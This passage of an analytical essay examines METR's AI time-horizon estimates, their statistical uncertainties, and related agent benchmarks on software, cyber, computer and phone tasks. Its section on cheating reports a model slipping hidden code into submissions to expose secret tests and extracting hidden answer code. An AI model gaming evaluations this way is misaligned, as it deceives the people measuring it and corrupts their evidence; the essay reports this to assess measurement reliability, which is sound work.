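*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's original study, estimated that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's o3, then one of the leading models, had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, and improved logical reasoning and tool use. Reliability and adaptation correspond to the step accuracy and error repair of the last section, but the trend alone can't show how much each contributed.

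In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It also corrected or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The table compares the doubling times METR calculated with the old and new tasks, with its confidence intervals in brackets. The last column converts the newer estimates into growth per year.

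| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The figure for the whole period barely changed, partly because METR didn't test the models from before 2023 on the new tasks and reused their old estimates. Among the models it retested, horizons fell for old models and rose for recent ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR attributes these shifts to the new tasks, which probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A moderate change in the choice of tasks therefore shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The 89-day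 figure deserves the most caution, since it comes from the shortest period and METR gave no interval for it.

METR's report of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses a suite with far longer tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time of about 110 days, or tenfold growth per year, lies between the January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

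The two new figures fit METR's earlier measurements. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra seven months later. At a doubling every 3.6 months, 12 hours would have grown to 46 hours by then, a little more than a standard working week. The agreement is only rough, because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours and the two estimates are based on different tasks.

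### What a doubling implies for tasks of each length

If all models have the same slope, b, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success by 2^b on tasks of every length. With a slope of 1, a tenfold increase in the horizon means a tenfold increase in the odds. A year of progress at the current pace would then raise the success rate from 1% to 9% on the tasks a model finds hardest, from 20% to 71% on tasks somewhat beyond its horizon, and from 90% to 99% on tasks it already does well.

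The same steady improvement produces all three changes, but a user would notice the second much more than the others. The exponential trend is therefore good evidence for the weak form of the claim, a parallel shift.

The slope also determines how long it takes models to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time. If the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon, as with a slope of 1, this takes two doublings of the horizon, or about seven months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the 50% horizon is 14 times the 80% horizon, it takes almost four doublings, or nearly 14 months.

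### Are the curves getting flatter?

If curves are getting flatter, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon should rise. Under METR's formula, this ratio equals 4^(1/b), where b is the slope, so it is 4 for a slope of 1 and 16 for a slope of 0.5.

On METR's original suite, gains appear to rise strongly with task length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 4. Claude Opus 4.5, from that November, had horizons of 289 and 27 minutes, a ratio of about 11. The 50% horizon had grown almost fivefold and the 80% horizon less than twofold. Commenters on the forecast post *metr time horizons now 10x year* found this odd because the two horizons had previously grown at the same rate.

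The fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5 is probably too flat, perhaps because of a few failures on short tasks or a poor match between the formula and the data. If the curves were accurate, they would confirm the strong form of the claim. The slope falls from 1.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 0.6 for Opus 4.5, and the newer model's odds of success are 1.4 times the older one's on 15-minute tasks, 4.6 times on 4-hour tasks and 8 times on 16-hour tasks. But the same curves imply that Opus 4.5 is less reliable than 3.7 Sonnet on any task shorter than about 7 minutes, which is hard to believe of a much stronger model.

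The estimates are also too imprecise to conclude much from two models. METR's interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. If the true value were 110 minutes and the 80% horizon were still 27 minutes, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon would be about 4, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

METR's enlarged suite allows a comparison over three years. The table uses the estimates METR had published by February 2026, all based on the same 228 tasks.

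| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied slope b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 37 seconds | 5.7 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes | 29 seconds | about 8 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 14 | 0.53 |

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon rises again, though less abruptly than between the two Claude models on the older suite. Both horizons grew exponentially from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon grew about 250-fold, doubling about every 133 days, while the 80% horizon grew about 100-fold, doubling about every 158 days.

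In March, METR reported a mistake in the regularization of its curves and corrected its estimates. Regularization is a penalty added when fitting a curve that pulls the slope towards zero. Too much of it makes every curve too flat and every ratio too high, and the corrected figures suggest that this had happened. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's March 2026 horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original suite as about 55 and 20 minutes. With these figures, the ratio falls from 4 to 2.8 and the slope rises from 1.0 to about 1.4. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell from 14.5 hours to the 12 hours that Lee reports.

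This correction matters most for models whose results contain little information about the slope, because the penalty has more influence on their curves. A model that solves nearly all the tasks, for example, has few failures from which to estimate how success declines. The mistake may therefore have flattened the newest models' curves most, producing part or all of the rise in the table. Comparing the corrected ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the uncorrected one for Claude Opus 4.5 would also be wrong, because it would make the flattening look even larger than it did before.

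METR's comparison of curves on held-out tasks, which favoured one slope for all models, does not use ratios. Nguyen and Fithian repeated it with more measures. They divided METR's 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. They judged the predictions on 12 measures, combining four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. The shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of them.

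This is evidence against large differences in slope, and it covers models up to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which METR added in May 2026. But it doesn't rule out a gradual change, since the 25 extra slopes also add noise to the fit. There is more noise than you would expect from the number of runs, because repeated runs on the same task add little new information. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent, as METR's formula assumes.

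Letting the slope change steadily with release date would be a better test, since it adds only one parameter. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models don't use release dates, so they can't detect this kind of change. If curves with a drifting slope predicted the held-out tasks better than curves with a fixed slope, and the drift was downwards, METR's data would give real support to the strong form of the claim. The November suite is particularly suitable for this test because the newest AI models fail more of its tasks, which should make their slopes easier to estimate.

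### The stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the formula's straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all models and fitted to the results. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. On METR's tasks, a task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

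Curves of this kind predicted held-out results better than METR's formula with a shared slope on all 12 measures, though on some comparisons the difference could have been due to chance. Much of the improvement came from models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

Because of the flat stretch, the ratio of two horizons is a less reliable sign of flattening than it seems. Suppose each doubling of task length halves a model's odds of success, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where length has no effect. The table shows three hypothetical models, each with four times the previous model's odds of success on every task.

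| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 1 minute | 15 seconds | 4 |
| Middle | 64 minutes | 1 minute | 64 |
| Newest | 256 minutes | 64 minutes | 4 |

Each model improves on the last by the same amount in log-odds at every task length. Yet the ratio rises from 4 to 64 and then returns to 4, because first one horizon and then the other jumps across the flat stretch. METR's formula averages over the whole range of lengths, so its published ratios won't vary this much. But changes in them may partly reflect where a model's horizons lie rather than how well it handles long tasks.

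The flat stretch weakens METR's trend less. Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI an ability score based on its results on all the tasks, and equal steps in this score mean equal gains in log-odds of success. When rescaled, the scores almost matched the horizons from METR's shared-slope formula, and they were closer to those horizons than the ones from Nguyen and Fithian's own model were. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability at software tasks better than it measures the exact number of minutes a model can manage. On that reading, models have been gaining log-odds at a fairly steady rate, and the growth looks exponential because METR expresses it in terms of how long tasks take humans.

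Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows whether the relation between human time and difficulty will stay roughly linear for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty barely increased with human time beyond that point, a small improvement could raise horizons sharply, and if it increased steeply, horizons could stall even as models kept improving. METR's new tasks enter this range, so a doubling that brings the horizon to a working week need not represent the same amount of progress as earlier doublings.

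Outside METR's main suite, how long a task takes people is sometimes a poor guide to how hard it is for models. When METR tried its time-horizon method on video-understanding tasks, it found only a weak correlation between the time people needed and whether models succeeded. In such a field, a longer horizon is little evidence of greater capability, because models do about as well on tasks that take people a long time as on shorter ones.

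### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues also examined whether complexity matters apart from length. They rated tasks for messiness, or how much they share features of real work such as vague goals or unclear feedback. Agents succeeded less often on the messier tasks, but their success rates improved about as fast as on the cleaner ones.

This result is evidence against the worry that benchmark progress is confined to tidy problems, but it gives little support to Anthropic's suggestion that a new model's lead grows with complexity. If models had been getting better at handling vague goals faster than they were improving overall, they would probably have caught up on the messier tasks.

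The choice of measure again affects how strongly the result counts against the suggestion. Suppose success rises from 40% to 60% on clean tasks and from 10% to 30% on messy ones. Both gains are 20 percentage points, but the odds of success multiply by 2.3 on the clean tasks and by 3.9 on the messy ones. When success on messy tasks starts low, gains that are equal in percentage points can therefore still grow with messiness in log-odds.

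The comparison dates from 2025 and covers a narrow range of tasks, because even the messier ones in METR's suite were self-contained and a program could score them. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. That finding lowers the estimated success rate but doesn't show whether newer models have gained more or less. To separate the effects of length and complexity, researchers would need to give several generations of models tasks that take people equally long but differ greatly in messiness. METR's judgment tasks of November 2026 extend the range towards vaguer work, but so far they cover too short a period to establish a reliable trend.

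## How far can results on the longest tasks be trusted?

METR has the least data on the longest tasks, which matter most to the claim that AI gains grow with task length. Of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 suite, 31 take people eight hours or longer, only five take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than about 30 hours. METR had measured human times for five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. The older suite had measured times for six of its 14 long tasks, so METR more than doubled the number of long tasks without increasing the number with measured times.

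### A handful of tasks

Suppose an older model solves one of the five tasks of 16 hours or more. If a newer model solves two, its odds of success are 2.7 times as high, and if it solves three, they are six times as high. If its odds on one-hour tasks are four times the older model's, a difference of one solved long task determines whether its lead appears to shrink or grow with task length.

METR's estimates have wide uncertainty intervals, from 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the Opus 4.6 estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. The two models may still be distinguishable even though their intervals overlap, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and both models faced the same ones.

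Adding more long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR enlarged its suite in January, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### When a model solves almost everything

To find the length at which success drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails. The strongest models fail few of its tasks, so METR has to extrapolate the fitted curve from shorter ones. The table shows how this affects the estimate for a hypothetical model that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, assuming METR's formula exactly fits the model's results at one and eight hours.

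| Success on 8-hour tasks | Slope b | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.65 | 30 hours |
| 75% | 0.53 | 64 hours |
| 80% | 0.39 | 280 hours |

Solving one or two more of METR's 31 long tasks raises the success rate on them by about five percentage points, but it multiplies the time horizon by two to four and makes the curve noticeably flatter.

Until March 2026, METR applied a penalty that flattened its curves. METR (2026) explained in a note that month that the penalty affected the 50% horizons of the strongest models most. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a flatter curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had lowered the 50% horizons of the weakest models, and had generally lowered 80% horizons.

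The correction lowered the ratio of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon from 14 to about 10. The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the older suite fell by a similar proportion, from 4 to 2.8. The penalty therefore probably doesn't explain why the ratio is higher for newer models.

A few failures on very easy tasks may explain more of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, bringing the ratio between them below 4.5. The 50% horizon fell because the logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there had flattened the whole curve and moved its 50% point towards longer tasks.

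METR also tried other curves, and its estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most of the alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons, but the new estimates generally stayed within the published intervals. METR still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

### How long would a person take?

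METR calculates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 4. A task estimated at 16 hours could actually take 4 hours or 64. The tasks with the longest recorded times are also more likely to be overestimates, just as the top score in an exam is more likely to include some luck.

METR's adjustment for this noise cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours and 38 minutes. But METR warns against relying on that figure, because adding a similar amount of noise in simulations sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. In a simpler check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, and recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%.

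A possible error in the opposite direction is that METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, which makes tasks that most people failed look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed human attempts, which raised horizons by 28 to 47%. An error shared by all tasks and as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes half as long as METR recorded, every horizon halves, but the rate of growth and the slopes stay the same.

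This limits what follows from Witkin's criticism of METR's human testers. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. For HCAST, its main source of longer tasks, the original study used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from so few people to software engineers as a whole, and that paying them $50 to $100 an hour rewarded slow work. METR also offered bonuses for speed, though. On a task that took people eight hours on average, someone paid $75 an hour would earn an extra $600 for being the fastest. But a tester who didn't expect to be the fastest could still earn more by taking longer.

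If METR's testers were slower than experts by the same proportion on every task, its horizons are too long, but its comparison of short and long tasks is sound. The comparison is skewed only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. METR's testers are generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in a task's particular field could be up to ten times faster. The error might well grow with task length, because such expertise may save a larger share of the time on a long task, where newcomers have more to learn.

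Witkin's complaint about realism also applies more to how often models succeed than to how fast they improve. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, so the headline time horizon probably overstates what those models could do with vague instructions. But METR found that success rates improved about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones.

### When a model cheats

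In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed a task's secret tests. On another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally scores runs in which a model cheats as failures, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR considered none of the three estimates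 robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

Cheating can distort results most on long tasks, even if a model is no more inclined to cheat on them than on short ones. The table is based on a hypothetical model that cheats successfully in half of the runs it would otherwise fail, and never cheats in the others.

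| Task length | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating runs left out | Cheating counts as success | Odds multiply by (success instead of failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 97% | 97.5% | 2.1 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 67% | 75% | 3 |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% | 60% | 6 |

The model rarely fails short tasks, so cheating barely raises its success rate on them. On long tasks, cheating triples the success rate. If an older model had the same abilities but never cheated, and METR missed the newer model's cheating, the newer model would wrongly appear to have improved, most of all on long tasks.

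Models may also cheat more often on long tasks, since solving them honestly is harder and a longer run gives more time to find a flaw in the scoring. Excluding the cheating runs isn't a solution either, because for Sol it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

### Length or topic?

Longer tasks may also differ from shorter ones in subject. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) argued that leading models had progressed that year through the range from one to four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. Most HCAST tasks of roughly this length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. Their descriptions were public, and developers were already training models in both skills for commercial reasons. A developer could therefore raise its score considerably, even unintentionally, if its model solved one or two more of these tasks.

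Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours but on none of the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. The post speculates that Anthropic had avoided training the model in hacking because of the risk of misuse. If so, the drop was due to the topic of the tasks rather than their length. A later model with more training in hacking would then appear to have improved especially on long tasks.

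METR staff replied in the comments. One showed that other curves also produce an exponential trend, because the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Another, who was one of the original paper's main authors, agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons for caution. In January, METR (2026) published that author's longer response, which defended the core results but warned that many people overstate how precise the horizons are. These replies answer the suggestion that the choice of curve creates the exponential trend, but they don't show that a gain on METR's few long tasks is due to length rather than topic.

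A later result has the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average success rate of 97% on four of the eight-hour AI research problems in RE-Bench, against 25% for Opus 4.5. RE-Bench is public, and without METR's public tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks focus on optimisation, in which an agent keeps improving a program's performance, and that the model seems particularly good at this type of problem. It suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%, which is some evidence against Witkin's worry that models have memorised answers from the internet.

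Commenters raised a related objection to METR's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Both models did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. If success generally declined very little over this range, a small improvement could move a model's 50% horizon from 2 hours to 16. But Nguyen and Fithian found that across 26 models, difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length beyond 30 minutes, so the two models' results may come from the mix of topics at each length.

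The same commenters noted that Opus 4.5 solved none of the 16- to 32-hour tasks, although its curve implied a success rate of around 25%. This is weak evidence against the curve, because there were only five such tasks, and a model with a 25% chance of solving each would fail all five about 24% of the time.

### What the November tasks change

METR's November 2026 suite reduces the need to extrapolate. Its tasks are much longer, so the best models fail more often and the curve can be fitted to data on both sides of the 50% point. A horizon of a working week now falls within the range of task lengths. The open-ended tasks also partly address Witkin's complaint about realism. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these tasks but said that much more work was needed.

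Human completion times remain uncertain, perhaps more so than before, because METR had to estimate them for the added tasks. Measuring them would be expensive, since METR pays testers at least $50 an hour. By Lee's calculation, one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many testers would have to leave their jobs to make it. METR's usual four attempts would cost $32,000. If METR's estimates are no more accurate than before, a task it puts at 40 hours could plausibly take 10 hours or 160. Over many tasks, individual errors partly offset one another, but a shared tendency to overestimate long projects would not cancel out.

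Longer tasks also give models more opportunities to cheat. Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities they tested as "getting harder to measure".

### Which errors exaggerate the gains and which hide them?

Noise in the human times can make the newest models' curves look flatter than they are. METR finds that this noise lowers models' 80% horizons generally but had little effect on 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5. METR's adjustment for the noise reduces the ratio of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon from about 10 to 6, which removes much of the apparent flattening. Undetected cheating can also make the newest models' curves look flatter if newer models cheat more. Training on topics that are common among long tasks can have the same effect, although the models really have improved at those topics.

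Other errors could hide a real gain. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. Success would then appear to fall too steeply with task length, especially for newer models, whose horizons lie among these tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR, and considers it the one bias that could change the doubling time. Scoring every cheating run as a failure also understates ability when the model could have solved the task without cheating. The January suite had no week-long projects, so it could not have detected a special gain on them.

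The errors METR has estimated mostly exaggerate the flattening, so the rising ratio of the two horizons only weakly supports the strong form of the developers' claim. But nobody has measured the errors that would hide a gain, so METR's data don't refute the claim either. A cleaner test would compare models only on long tasks that people have timed and on which no model cheated, but the January suite had at most five such tasks of eight hours or more.

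## Do other agent benchmarks show larger gains on longer tasks?

METR's suite consists mostly of software tasks, so its patterns might not hold for browsing the web or using a phone. Several other benchmarks report results by task length, number of steps, or how much time or computation the model may use. Where they allow a fair comparison, newer models usually improve on both short and long tasks. Some benchmarks show larger gains in log-odds on long tasks, but usually on so few tasks that chance could explain the difference.

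### Time horizons in other domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the time-horizon method to nine benchmarks, using existing public scores. When a benchmark had scores for individual tasks or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, METR estimated each model's horizon and slope together.

Most published scores are single totals, which can't determine both a model's horizon and the slope of its success curve. For those benchmarks, METR assumed that every model had the average slope from METR's own suite, a b of about 0.87, and found the horizon that would produce the model's score. An error in the assumed slope can distort the horizon considerably. A model that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of more than 12 hours if b is 0.87, but only about 4 hours if b is 1.5. Giving every model the same slope also assumes that improvement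 shifts the success curve without changing its steepness, so these estimates can't show whether the curves have flattened.

The human times were rough too. For LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, METR estimated 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long one of its researchers had needed when preparing for job interviews.

Even so, results were similar in several domains. In software, competitive programming, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. Tesla's driver-assistance system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every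 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

Length predicted difficulty poorly in some domains. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its 50% horizon would be more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that questions about long videos don't take more steps to answer than questions about short ones. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

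The benchmarks with more detailed scores offer some evidence on flattening. On METR's own suite, LiveCodeBench and a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, weaker and stronger models had similar slopes, which indicates a parallel shift. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond and on the video questions, the slope fell as models approached the maximum score. This looks like flattening, but METR doesn't consider horizons reliable in that range and says mislabelled answers may be a cause on GPQA Diamond. Wrong answer keys, like broken tasks, can create a false appearance of flattening.

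### Cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, concentrating on the 80% horizon. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that both the 50% and the 80% horizons were doubling every 8 months. Equal growth at both levels suggests a parallel shift. By February 2026, AISI had revised the doubling time of the 80% horizon to 4.7 months, which raised the estimated growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI is unsure whether these models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

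The two newest models did so well on the longest tasks that the suite could no longer measure how far they had advanced. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and none takes more than 12. AISI allows models 2.5 million tokens (small units of text) per task. Within that limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them.

A gain this large on long tasks doesn't show that the curves have flattened. AISI puts the 80% horizon of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 16 minutes. If its curve had a slope of 1, the model would succeed on about 12% of eight-hour tasks. Raising that to 95% would multiply the odds of success by more than 140, but the same multiplication on 16-minute tasks would raise success only from 80% to 99.8%. Distinguishing that from a much smaller improvement would take hundreds of attempts at short tasks. Experts had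 also timed only a few of the six longest tasks, so these tasks may be easier than their estimated lengths suggest.

### Partial progress and full completion

AISI also tests models on a simulated attack on a small corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, 38% more, and finished the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. The gain therefore looks larger when measured by full completion than by average progress.

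The table shows why the two measures differ so much. It assumes that the 32 steps come in a fixed order, that a model is equally likely to succeed at each, and that the first failure ends the attempt.

| Step accuracy | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 97.5% | 22 | 44% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

From the first row to the last, average progress triples, while the completion rate rises more than twentyfold. The same change in step accuracy therefore looks gradual when measured by average progress and sudden when measured by completion rate.

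The average progress of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is close to the values in the second and third rows, but both models finished less often than predicted there. This could be because a few late steps are much harder than the rest, as in Hilton's account of why long tasks are difficult. It could also be chance, since a model with a 19% chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about one time in eight.

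The gain in completion is also uncertain because each model made so few attempts. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview by chance about 11% of the time. But a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested later, finished 6 of 10 attempts. A gap that large would arise between equally good models less than 1% of the time.

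Partial progress and completion can also change independently. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim using evidence from emails and bank records. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average. An agent must satisfy every checkpoint to complete a task, but it earns a partial score for those it satisfies.

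When agents could take only one action at a time, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 13.9%, but their partial scores were almost the same, at 49.3% and 49.1%. When agents could combine several actions, Opus 4.8 led by more in partial score (54.8% against 48.9%) than in completion (20.6% against 18.2%). Differences of a few tasks may be noise, however.

### Computer and phone tasks by length

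*OSWorld 2.0* reports how often four models completed tasks, grouped by how long the tasks take people. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, come from the same developer, but Opus belongs to a more expensive line, so they differ in more than generation. On tasks of less than 90 minutes, Sonnet completed 6 of 46 and Opus completed 9. On longer tasks, Sonnet completed 4 of 62 and Opus completed 5 of 61. Opus's odds of success were therefore 1.6 times Sonnet's on the shorter tasks and 1.3 times Sonnet's on the longer ones. If Opus had completed one more long task, the two gains would have been about equal.

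None of the four models completed any of the 17 tasks estimated to take people more than 163 minutes. Each completed at most 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes, so their 50% horizons on this kind of work are probably well below 45 minutes. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on software tasks was already 12 hours.

Human completion time also explained less of the difficulty in OSWorld 2.0 than in METR's software tasks. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents. Some of these require reacting to a moving screen, which is easy for people, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots may click where a button used to be.

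*AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a larger sample and a cleaner comparison between model generations. It tests agents on 557 tasks in simulated phone apps, such as those for shopping, messaging and travel, and groups the tasks by how many steps a person needs. The table compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5 from August 2025 and GPT-5.5 from April 2026.

| Steps a person needs | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Gain in percentage points | Ratio of success rates | Cut in failures | Odds multiply by |
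|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 44% | 59% | 16 | 1.4 | 28% | 1.9 |
| 6 to 10 | 31% | 52% | 21 | 1.7 | 30% | 2.4 |
| 11 or more | 14% | 27% | 13 | 1.9 | 16% | 2.3 |

These results fit a parallel shift well. As in the hypothetical example, the gain in percentage points is largest on tasks of medium length, and the ratio of success rates rises with length. The odds improved slightly more on the longer tasks, but chance could easily explain the difference.

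Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5 in all three groups. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed 2.0 did worse than version 1.6, and its odds of success fell by about a quarter on the shortest tasks and by half on the longest. If new models sometimes lose the most ground on long tasks, a single release that gains the most on long tasks is weak evidence of a trend.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) published Meta's InteractiveBench in October in *InteractiveWorld*. InteractiveBench includes one of the Fable models that Anthropic's claim is about. In this benchmark, an AI assistant sees through the eyes of a simulated person and tells that person what to do, for example when cleaning up a laboratory. Two of its six categories, Guidance and Planning, consist of what its creators call long-horizon tasks.

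Whether Claude Fable 5.1 gained more on these tasks depends on which older model serves as the comparison:

| Model | Guidance and Planning (40 tasks) | Other categories (80 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 completed | 30 completed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 completed | 32 completed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 completed | 41 completed |

Fable 5.1's odds of success are 2.6 times those of Opus 4.8 on the long-horizon tasks and 1.8 times on the others. They are 1.2 times those of Opus 5 on the long-horizon tasks and 1.6 times on the others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 completed as many long-horizon tasks as Fable 5.1, so its lead over them came entirely from the other categories. The categories differ in subject as well as length, and different results on a few tasks could reverse either Opus comparison, but this is not the pattern we would expect from Anthropic's claim.

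Two other benchmarks add little evidence. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) divided tasks into three groups by how many turns models took and found that leading models had clear advantages in all three. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) tested Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 variants on tasks of increasing length in a simulated physical environment. Claude's success rate fell from 96% to 4% as the tasks got longer, and the GPT-5 variants' rate fell from 93% to 7%. The models date from the same year and come from different developers, so the results show little about progress between generations.

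### Horizons based on estimated human times

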